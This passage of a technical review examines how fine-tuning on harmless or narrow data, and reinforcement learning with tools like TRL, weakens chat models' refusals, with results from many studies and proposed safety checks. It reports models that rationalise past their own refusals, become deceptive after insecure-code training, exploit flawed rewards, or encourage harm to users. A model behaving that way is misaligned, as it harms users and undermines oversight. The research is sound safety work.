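Research papers and defaults can also reinforce each other. Hugging Face justifies β = 0 by citing recent papers that found the penalty unnecessary, and calls leaving it out "common practice". Now that β = 0 is the default, users who never considered the question also omit the penalty, and their work makes the practice look more widely accepted than it is. One of the cited papers, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, which had none of a chat model's safety training to lose. The TRL default also applies to chat models,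 including the one in the quick-start example.

Even users who try to reproduce the original method may get a different penalty. *DeepSeekMath* reports a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.04. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which offers ready-made settings for published methods, incorrectly states that the paper gives no hyperparameters. It instead uses β = 0.001 from DeepSeek-R1, a later model, which is one-fortieth of the reported value.

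Users choosing a LoRA rank mostly have examples to guide them. The Axolotl file sets the rank to 32 and α to 64, but only as an illustration for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A study that names only its toolkit and method leaves out much of what determines how much fine-tuning changed its model.

### What the logs record

During SFT, TRL records metrics including the loss, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, the entropy of its predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) and the size of the gradients. It computes these on the training data, or on a separate evaluation set if the user provides one, so they wouldn't reveal a change in how the model answers harmful requests.

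The DPO log also gives the average reward of the chosen answers, which is β times their log ratio and provides more information about drift. If this reward becomes negative, the preferred answers are on average less probable than before training. In the earlier example, with a log ratio of −3 and β = 0.1, it would be −0.3. The reward margin would still be 0.5 and the share of correctly ranked pairs could be 100 per cent, so a user who watched only those two figures would think training was going well. Hugging Face notes that DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected answers less probable, not by making preferred ones more probable. The chosen reward covers only the prompts in the dataset.

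For GRPO, TRL logs rewards, answer lengths, the share of groups with identical scores and the share of tokens affected by clipping. It logs the KL divergence from the reference model only if β isn't zero. β is zero by default, which removes both the penalty on drift and the only logged measure of it. A user who wants to measure drift with almost no penalty could set a very small β, but this requires extra computation for a reference model.

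### Missing safety checks

Hugging Face's documentation of the three trainers does not describe any test of refusals before or after training. TRL does not add safety examples to the user's data or log a refusal rate.

Hugging Face plans to add automatic warnings to TRL, because users tend to judge a run by a falling loss curve and a few good samples. Its three examples are warnings about unused graphics memory, groups of answers with nearly identical rewards, and probability ratios that often exceed the clipping limits. It also wants TRL to detect when a model is exploiting its reward function or drifting away from its expected range of text. The drift warning comes closest to a safety check, but to work as one, TRL would have to measure drift on harmful requests as well as on the training prompts.

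The comparison with the eight other systems has rows for supported methods, hardware, release dates and downloads, but none for safety evaluation, so it doesn't show whether any of them tests safety. Axolotl and Unsloth use TRL's trainers, so they would have to add their own safety check, as would LLaMA-Factory for its preference training. Specialised research tools such as TamperBench test safety after fine-tuning, but TamperBench exists to compare how well models withstand such training.

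Users could add a safety check to TRL without a new training method, because all the trainers accept callbacks, which run the user's own code at chosen points in training. A callback could send the model a fixed set of harmful requests before the first step and after each epoch, pass the replies to a safety judge and log the harmful response rate. GRPO reward functions can already log their own metrics.

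The SFT trainer also accepts several evaluation datasets at once. A user could put task examples in one and harmful requests paired with the starting chat model's refusals in another. A rising loss on the second set would mean that those refusals were becoming less probable. For example, if the average loss on a 20-token refusal rose from 0.2 to 0.3 nats per token, the model would be e², or about 7, times less likely to produce that exact text. This check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything, but it is only an early warning. The model may still refuse in different words, so the user would have to generate replies and check them to find out.

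## What supervised fine-tuning on harmless data does to refusals

### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first evidence that harmless training data can weaken refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They used Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with answers, for both models, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images, only for Llama. For Llama, they ran full fine-tuning for one epoch with the officially recommended batch size and learning rate.

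To test the models, they wrote or collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5. The harmful response rate, in per cent, counts only replies that scored 5:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |
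| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |

The starting rates differ slightly for the same model because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The loss was partial, since more than four in five of Llama's replies still scored below 5. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning drew harmful replies more often than other requests, in both models and with every dataset.

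Refusals can weaken within a few training steps. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 1.5 per cent of harmful requests before training. After ten steps on SAMSum, a dataset of chat messages with summaries, it answered 22.1 per cent, and after more than 600 steps 25.5 per cent. On a dataset of database queries, the figures were 13.6 and 14.9 per cent. The first ten steps accounted for 86 per cent of the rise on SAMSum and 90 per cent on the database queries, so stopping after ten steps would have prevented little of it.

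Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a different pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. They measured safety with a reward model that gives safer replies higher scores. The score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were changing fastest, then dropped below 1 as the changes slowed. The Llama experiment used a different model and a different safety measure, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they show that no single number of steps is safe for every model.

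### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that weaken refusals most. Before training, their Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no fully harmful reply to any of 520 requests. These are the harmful response rates after training, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
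|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 chosen as most damaging | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The chosen Alpaca examples did more damage than 100 openly harmful examples, which led to a rate of 65.8 per cent. Examples chosen with this one model also weakened Llama-2-13B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Many of the chosen examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems, and random samples of mathematics data did more damage than random samples of general instructions.

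That is a problem for users, because many of them fine-tune on mathematics. But the subject of the data doesn't determine the outcome. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on school mathematics, the rate rose by less than two points for Llama 3.1 8B and fell for Qwen 3 4B.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, searched for outliers, examples that are unusual for the model. They used Qi and colleagues' test requests and 1-to-5 scale. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning. The average barely changed after fine-tuning on 100 random examples (1.13 with Alpaca, 1.21 with Dolly), but 100 outliers raised it to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly.

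Fine-tuning on examples with very short answers also weakened refusals, but the model then answered harmful requests in a word or two, so its answers were of little practical use. The training also made it worse at ordinary conversation.

Both teams were looking for the worst case, which someone gathering data in the ordinary way is unlikely to produce, so the random samples are a better guide to benign fine-tuning. But a narrow dataset could come closer to the worst case by accident. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that small datasets whose questions all had a similar format could be even more damaging than the examples He and colleagues had chosen.

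Both the questions and the answers in a harmless dataset affect how much safety a model loses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares training on the original Alpaca and Dolly answers with training on the model's own answers to the same questions. The model's own answers did much less damage. With the Dolly questions, they made the model safer after one epoch, though it ended slightly less safe than it began. The training procedure was the same, so the damage came mainly from learning unfamiliar answers. This fits the SFT loss, in which tokens the model already expects produce small gradients.

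### Similarity to the safety data

Hsiung and colleagues asked whether refusals are more fragile when the new data resemble the data that taught the model to refuse. The data behind most released chat models are not public, so they built their own models. They trained pretrained Llama 2 models on 52,000 general conversations, plus safety examples that paired harmful prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies. For each later task, they made one version with the safety examples most similar to the task data, one with the least similar and one with a random selection. Then they fine-tuned all three on the task. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmful response rates after fine-tuning were, in per cent:

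| Model and new data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.84 | 53.33 | 48.67 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.33 | 76.33 | 70.00 |

The least similar safety data gave the lowest harmful response rate in every comparison, including four more with 1,000 safety examples. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 10.33 points, is the gap between most and least similar in the last row. The other gaps ranged from 3 to 8.67 points, and in three of the eight comparisons random selection gave the highest rate. The last row overstates the effect because the two 13B models already differed before fine-tuning, when the harmful response rate, averaged over the tasks, was 16.67 per cent with the most similar safety data and 10.33 per cent with the least similar.

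The amount of safety data made more difference. After training on SAMSum, the 7B model's rate was between 47.67 and 55 per cent with 1,000 safety examples, between 35.67 and 39 per cent with 5,000, and 29.67 per cent with all roughly 7,700 available. These rates are high partly because the models had little safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained far more thoroughly, reached only 25.5 per cent on the same data in the ten-step experiment, though that experiment used a different test.

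*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence from training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, Dolly and Orca, a dataset of detailed explanations by GPT-4. Orca was the most similar of the three to a public safety dataset but did almost no damage to safety. The harmful response rate was 0 per cent after 15,000 Orca examples and 0.19 per cent after 50,000, compared with 15.96 per cent for Dolly and 18.46 per cent for Alpaca.

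Kim and colleagues doubt that similarity explains this, because even Orca's similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three datasets also differ in many ways besides similarity, and the public safety dataset was not the one that Meta used. Hsiung and colleagues provide stronger evidence on similarity because they changed only the safety data. The Orca result is still important because it shows that a user can train a chat model on tens of thousands of harmless instructions without a measurable loss of safety on simple harmful requests.

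### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made models lose more of their safety behaviour. Kim and colleagues later argued that much of this damage comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable conflict between new skills and safety. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before each weight update. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation all reduced the harmful response rate.

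The table compares standard settings with the best ones they found, after training on Dolly. The simple requests come from AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, and the jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the request. Figures are harmful response rates in per cent:

| Model | Simple requests, standard | Simple requests, best | Jailbreaks, standard | Jailbreaks, best |
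|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.96 | 4.62 | 57.50 | 48.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.46 | 13.27 | 83.10 | 66.70 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.04 | 18.27 | 79.95 | 65.65 |

Training settings strongly affect whether a fine-tuned model still refuses simple harmful requests. They help much less against jailbreaks, so a model that passes a simple refusal test after careful training may still be easy to jailbreak. With Alpaca as the training data, the best settings lowered Llama's rate of harmful responses from 18.46 to 8.08 per cent, still well above the 0.3 per cent that Qi and colleagues measured before fine-tuning.

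On a general conversation test scored out of 10, the Llama model trained on Dolly scored 4.89 with the best settings and 4.46 with the standard ones, so the gain did not simply come from learning less. Its score on complex but harmless prompts fell slightly, from 80.48 to 74.76. Finding the best settings took many runs, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a search is expensive. A user who doesn't test refusals also can't tell which run was the safest.

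Training for more epochs doesn't reliably make a model less safe. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model trained for too long on Alpaca also becomes worse at composing harmful answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the harmful response rate stayed high over many epochs when the learning rate was high. With a lower learning rate, the harmful response rate fell from 15.56 to 8.56 per cent, while conversation quality stayed similar or improved.

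TRL's default learning rate for SFT is 0.00002, the same rate Qi and colleagues used for Llama. But they trained on 128 examples per step, while TRL's default on a single GPU is 8. In both studies, smaller batches were associated with a greater loss of safety. Accumulating gradients over 16 batches would raise the number of examples per step to 128 without requiring more memory.

### LoRA and other adapters

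Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model train a small add-on, called an adapter, instead of all the weights. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,982 adapters on Hugging Face and found that 96 per cent used LoRA. The study also compared LoRA with three rarer methods. IA3 trains vectors that strengthen or weaken signals inside the model. Prompt tuning trains a few artificial token vectors and puts them in front of the user's text. P-tuning is a more elaborate version of prompt tuning.

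One study trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on about 20,800 examples from two cleaned conversation datasets, mostly with SFT and in some runs with DPO. It used Llama Guard 2 to classify replies to the requests from Qi and colleagues. Across 235 trained models, the share of safe replies fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between models. With LoRA and IA3, the median model became slightly safer, while prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to reduce safety.

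The starting model made a difference too:

| Starting model | Safe replies before training (%) | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.94 | Stable with all four methods |
| Gemma 7B | 92.12 | The only significant average fall |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.94 | The largest average improvement |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | The most variable, with gains from LoRA and IA3 and large losses from P-tuning |

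Mistral's developers had released it without specific safety training, so it had less safe behaviour to lose and more room to improve. Starting levels may also explain why the effect differed between kinds of harm. Malware was one of the areas where safety weakened most in the 2023 experiments, but here it was the only one of five significantly affected categories to improve. The starting models had given safe replies to only 67.5 per cent of malware requests on average. Their rates of safe replies had mostly started higher for child abuse, fraud, adult content and privacy, and replies in those categories became less safe.

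Unlike Kim and colleagues, Taraghi and colleagues found that learning rate and number of epochs had little effect. One reason may be that they used LoRA at rank 4, which limits how much training can change the model. Most of their settings also had a learning rate of 0.00002, a fifth of what Hugging Face suggests for SFT with LoRA. Another reason may be that they excluded 29 of the original 264 models. Ten failed to produce usable output, mainly at the high learning rate or with particular combinations of method and dataset, and the other 19 had deteriorated too much in conversation. Ordinary users would probably discard such models too, but excluding them could hide part of the effect of aggressive training.

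Another 96 models trained on programming tasks also became less safe overall than their starting models. Their safety did not differ significantly from that of models trained with matching settings on conversations.

In direct comparisons, LoRA weakens refusals less than full fine-tuning does. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Dolly, it answered 3.72 per cent of simple harmful requests with LoRA and 15.96 per cent with full fine-tuning at standard settings. On jailbreaks, the rates were 44.40 and 57.50 per cent. But LoRA can still erode safety. In *HyperSafe* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety, LoRA training raised average harmful response rates from between 1 and 5 per cent to between 19 and 31 per cent. Safety declined most after training on instruction-following and common-sense data.

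### Training on long reasoning traces

Developers often teach a model to reason before it answers through SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested how this affects safety. They had Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 mathematics problems and kept only the solutions with correct answers. Each solution had a long reasoning trace, with explorations and checks, and a short step-by-step summary. They then made a second dataset with the same problems and summaries but without the traces.

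The study trained the pretrained models Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and InternLM2.5-20B on each dataset for eight epochs. Training with traces substantially raised the harmful response rate of all three models, while training without them raised it much less. Since the mathematics was identical, the traces must account for most of the difference.

Most of the benefit of training also came from the traces. Training with them raised Qwen3-14B's score on competition problems from 14.7 to 66.0 per cent, while training without them raised it only to 17.0 per cent. Scores in programming, which the data didn't cover, rose from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent with traces and to 40.3 per cent without. A user who wants a better reasoning model therefore can't just leave the traces out.

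Before training, the models often refused harmful requests in a sentence or two. Afterwards, a typical response began with a warning, moved on to a justification such as "for educational purposes", and ended with harmful details surrounded by caveats. Ren and colleagues call this self-rationalisation and counted it using rules that match typical patterns. It appeared in 6.3 per cent of responses before training, 31.0 per cent after training without traces and 67.3 per cent after training with them.

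They suggest that the traces teach a general habit of trying another approach when stuck, which is the right thing to do in mathematics. When a request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's own tendency to refuse, and a long chain of reasoning gives it many chances to get around that tendency. Two papers from 2025 had already described such "self-jailbreaking" in reasoning models.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Across successive versions of the models trained with traces, self-rationalisation and harmful responses rose and fell almost together, with a correlation of 0.979. Training without traces produced no such relationship. But two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. Longer responses also contain more text that could match the rules. Both datasets allowed the same number of training steps, but the one with traces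 contained far more text, which may have changed the models more.

The experiment also started from pretrained models, whose refusals came from pretraining, so it doesn't directly measure how much of a chat model's safety training would survive. The Olmo 3 scores are consistent with its result, since the Think models were far less safe after SFT than the Instruct models. However, their training data differed in more than the traces.

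### Narrow flawed data

The training data discussed so far were all harmless, and the damage appeared when someone made a harmful request. Training on narrow, flawed data can cause a broader change called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained models only to write insecure code. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* recounts that these models then expressed hostility towards humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, even when nobody used a jailbreak or asked for anything harmful. The usual harmful response rate can miss this change because it covers only harmful requests.

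Later work found similar effects from other kinds of training. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of apparently harmless tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. Trying to make a model forget one narrow concept also changed its behaviour in unrelated areas. Several teams traced the misbehaviour to directions in the models' internal activity that recur across topics.

The same paper tests whether the effect extends to models that accept images. Gemma 3 4B was trained on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces, then tested on unrelated pictures and ordinary text prompts. Another model rated each reply from 0 (no misalignment) to 100, and the averages use the worst of three replies to each prompt. The average on pictures rose from 1.37 before training to 70.71 after training with a LoRA rank of 128. On text prompts it reached 41.19.

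With the smallest adapter, of rank 8, the score was 39.12 on pictures but 1.19 on text, so a developer who tested that model with text alone would have missed the problem. The scores count the worst of three replies, which makes them higher than a typical reply would get, but average scores showed the same trends.

Anyone who read the examples in this dataset would have noticed the flaw. Insecure code is harder to spot, particularly for non-programmers.

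### Why estimates of the loss differ so much

Published results range from near-total loss of refusals to no loss at all. Some of this variation occurs even with the same model and the same data. Four measurements of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Alpaca illustrate it:

| Study | Test requests | How a harmful response was identified | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 330 from their own collection | Top score from GPT-4 | 16.1 |
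| Kim and colleagues | AdvBench | No refusal phrase | 18.46 |
| He and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | Top score from GPT-3.5 | 34.6 |
| He and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | No refusal phrase | 43.6 |

The choice of judge accounts for the nine points between the last two rows. The difference between 18.46 and 43.6 per cent must have other causes, since both teams looked for refusal phrases in replies to AdvBench requests. Training settings are one likely cause. Another is that He and colleagues removed examples containing refusals from Alpaca before training, so nothing in their data reinforced refusing. Guan and colleagues used the same requests as Qi and colleagues and found an even smaller effect, with the average score rising by 0.20 compared with 0.74 in the original experiment.

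*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) states, citing earlier papers, that harmful response rates sometimes reach their maximum after fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples. In experiments by He and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues, 100 harmless examples had such a severe effect only when the researchers chose them for that purpose. With random examples, He and colleagues found a modest rise in harmful responses, and Guan and colleagues found almost none. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with sets of 100 examples, but those examples were openly harmful.

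The effect also depends on the starting model. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused nearly every harmful request, so its refusal rate could hardly rise. A model that refuses less to begin with can improve. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82 to 95 per cent. But newer models can still become less safe, as Qwen3-8B did when its safety score fell steeply after training on Dolly.

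The fine-tuning task affects both how much safety a model loses and how that loss is measured. Training on Alpaca or Dolly teaches a model to answer whatever it is asked, and *HyperSafe* also found some of its largest losses with instruction-following data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly used narrow question-answering tasks, where changes were often small. However, some of their models gave single-character replies, which a safety judge may count as harmless even though they are not refusals.

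## Whether preference and reinforcement fine-tuning preserve safety

DPO and GRPO use different training signals from SFT, so they may affect refusals differently. Researchers have studied their effects less than those of SFT, and the strongest claims concern GRPO with verifiable rewards.

### A favourable result for verifiable rewards

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training for mathematics or programming. Six of the trained models were trained with verifiable rewards, five using GRPO and one using REINFORCE++, and two others with SFT. The models answered 1,418 harmful requests from five test sets, and a safety judge labelled each reply as harmful or not.

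On average, the harmful response rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. Scores from a second judge, which rated the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 4, barely changed after reinforcement learning (−0.02) but rose sharply after SFT (+0.83). Cho and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without the usual loss of safety.

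The averages combine very different starting models. Pooling the five test sets for each model, with every request weighted equally, gives these harmful response rates in per cent:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (pretrained) | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8 | 51.0 | −8.8 |
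| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (pretrained) | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8 | 39.4 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | GRPO, programming | 14.5 | 15.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 | +34.3 |

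The average fall in the harmful-response rate comes entirely from two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model that already answered most harmful requests and so had few refusals to lose. The three runs that started from chat models all ended slightly less safe, by 2.3 points on average. The statistical test pooled all six runs and tested only for a rise in the average rate, so it could not detect an increase confined to the chat models.

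The rise in the 32B model came entirely from the largest test set, which has 1,000 requests. The rate there went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, a difference too large to put down to chance. On the other four sets combined, the rate stayed between 9 and 10 per cent.

GRPO still did much less damage than SFT to the same 32B chat model, but some of the gap may come from the data rather than the training method. Both SFT models had learned from long reasoning traces, which Ren and colleagues found far more damaging than the same mathematics without traces. The reinforcement learning models had no such traces to imitate.

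The SFT models also learned far more. On a competition with 30 problems, GRPO raised the 32B model's accuracy from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent, or one extra problem, while the SFT models reached 53.3 and 60.0 per cent. On school mathematics, GRPO raised the same model's accuracy from 95.5 to 95.6 per cent. A model that has learned so little has probably changed little in other ways too. A fairer test would compare the two methods at equal gains on the task and include other model families, since all the models here were versions of Qwen2.5.

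### The theorem behind the claim

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why verifiable rewards might preserve safety. They assume that each answer follows one of a finite number of paths, for example a refusal or a particular way of solving a problem. Path r has a fixed probability of earning the reward, g(r), and a fixed probability of being safe, s(r). With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible distribution over paths has the same form as the solution that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO:

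p*(r | x) = p_ref(r | x) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z(x)

If w(r) stands for the factor exp(g(r)/β), the average safety after training is E_ref[s · w] / E_ref[w], where E_ref is the average under the reference model. Subtracting the original average gives the change in safety:

E*[s] − E_ref[s] = Cov_ref(s, w) / E_ref[w]

The covariance is positive if safer paths tend to earn higher rewards and negative if they tend to earn lower ones. If safety and reward are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and training does not change average safety. Cho and colleagues expect safety and reward to be roughly independent in mathematics, because whether a solution is correct has little to do with whether it is safe.

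As an example where independence fails, suppose a model has two paths for some prompt. The unsafe path has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and the safe path has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0. With β = 1, the unsafe path's factor is e, or about 2.72, so its new probability is 0.272 / (0.272 + 0.9), or about 0.23. The probability of a safe answer therefore falls from 0.90 to 0.77, which matches the covariance formula's result of −0.155 / 1.172, or about −0.13. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the unsafe path's probability rises above 0.99.

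Such a reward could arise by accident. A checker that runs code against tests gives no reward for a refusal, so if some training prompts are borderline requests that the chat model sometimes declines, the model can earn reward on them only by complying.

Cho and colleagues prove a second limit for cases where reward and safety aren't independent. The change in safety can't exceed √χ², where χ² measures how unevenly training has reweighted the paths. In the example, this limit is 0.44 at β = 1 and 3.0 at β = 0.1. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the limit at β = 0.1 is uninformative. Their experiments used much smaller values of β, 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. With a penalty this weak, the theorem guarantees that safety is preserved only to the extent that reward and safety are independent.

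### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires a positive β. With β = 0, the formula divides by zero, and all distributions over the highest-scoring answers are equally good, regardless of how far they are from the reference model or how safe the answers are. TRL's default for GRPO is β = 0, so the theorem doesn't apply to training with that default.

A second gap is that the formula describes the best answers only to the training prompts. Like the SFT loss, it does not determine how a model trained on mathematics problems will answer harmful requests. The proof also applies only to a model that has reached the optimum, whereas real runs, including those of Cho and colleagues, stop before that point.

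The theorem therefore explains why a mathematics reward does not directly train a model to be less safe, but it can't establish that refusals will survive. The measured changes of 0.6 to 4.0 points in chat models are better evidence on that question. The safety scores of Olmo 3's Instruct models also changed little during reinforcement learning.

### Why learning from one's own answers may forget less

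GRPO's small effect may also have a cause that doesn't depend on a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty (β = 0). They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared SFT and GRPO models that had reached the same score on the new task.

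As GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on six older benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions, hardly changed. SFT models also improved on the new task, but their scores on those benchmarks fell substantially. The difference was largest for mathematics, where even small gains from SFT brought a sharp decline on the older benchmarks.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to where the training answers come from. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just generated. GRPO can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes writes, so among the many ways to solve a task, it tends to find one close to the original model. SFT trains the model towards the answers in the dataset, however unusual they are for that model.

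They illustrated the idea with a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose that for one such image the classifier starts with a probability of 0.5 for "4", 0.1 for "2" and 0.4 for odd digits. Reinforcement learning can make it always right by scaling up both correct labels in proportion, to 0.83 and 0.17, which gives a KL divergence from the starting model of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. SFT on data that always use the label "2" would also make it always right, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

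In the experiments with this classifier, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. For the language models, it explained 71 per cent. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave SFT the correct labels closest to the original model's own predictions, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers written by a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's results. A simpler on-policy method without negative examples also stayed close to the starting model. This suggests that negative examples, which another team had credited, are not what keeps reinforcement learning close to it.

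None of the six benchmarks measures refusals of harmful requests. Divergence on mathematics problems predicted the loss of other abilities fairly well, but it may not predict the loss of refusals as well. The explanation does fit the earlier finding that SFT on a model's own answers damages safety much less than SFT on a dataset's original answers.

### When the reward favours harmful or careless answers

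Staying close to the starting model helps less if the reward favours bad behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. They used another language model's estimate of how satisfied a user would be, rather than a verifiable reward. Half of the users welcomed harmful advice; one wanted approval for starting to smoke to stay thin. The other half gave feedback that roughly matched good advice.

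Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more a model encouraged harm among the first group than among the second. Larger models developed a smaller gap as therapy chatbots (the correlation between size and gap was −0.84), but a bigger gap as general advice chatbots (+0.81) and as chatbots that discussed politics (+0.72). A larger model therefore isn't necessarily safer.

In follow-up tests, part of the reversal came from how the task was framed. Describing the chatbot as a therapist in the advice setting was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Matching the therapy result also required removing hints in the users' writing style, such as signs that they needed approval. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit reason for caution but are also better at noticing which users would enjoy harmful advice.

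Safety training gave some protection. In the therapy setting, two pretrained models of about 7 billion parameters became as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size did little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, because GRPO has little harmful advice to reinforce when a chat model rarely writes any.

They contrast this with an earlier study that used KTO, which sampled one answer to each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten best and ten worst. If a model gives harmful advice once in 200 answers, a batch of 160 has a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one such answer, compared with 2.5 per cent for one of their groups of five. This protection is only partial, because their runs generated about 1,500 answers to users who welcomed harm, so the same model would still produce around seven or eight harmful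 answers for GRPO to reinforce.

Behaviour before training predicted the outcome poorly. Three Qwen1.5 models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started with no measurable gap. The 4B model still showed none for the first half of training, then changed sharply and ended up worse than the two smallest models. Most existing safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would become harmful.

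Training on a verifiable reward can also make a model careless if the reward gives too little weight to rare cases. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model, with TRL's GRPO trainer. The model had to ask a simulated patient record for findings and then choose an action. The reward was the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for every question.

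In the diagnosis task, the average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285 over three training runs, while the average on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The model had learned to ask fewer questions, 1.8 per case instead of 2.5, although the best possible strategy needed about 3.9. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the fall on those cases lowered the overall average by 0.002. Two cases are far too few to measure the fall precisely.

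The pattern recurred in a prescription-renewal task, where the model had first learned a careful procedure through SFT. GRPO raised the average reward from 0.318 to 0.431 and cut the average number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3, but the reward on the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. This result comes from a single run, but it is closer to fine-tuning a safe model, since training removed careful behaviour the model already had. In the diagnosis task, rewarding informative questions raised the average reward to 0.313 and kept the high-risk reward at 0.157, almost the same as before training.

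The two studies show that GRPO can weaken some forms of caution when the reward favours less cautious behaviour, but neither measured refusals of plainly harmful requests.

### Toxicity, bias and over-refusal

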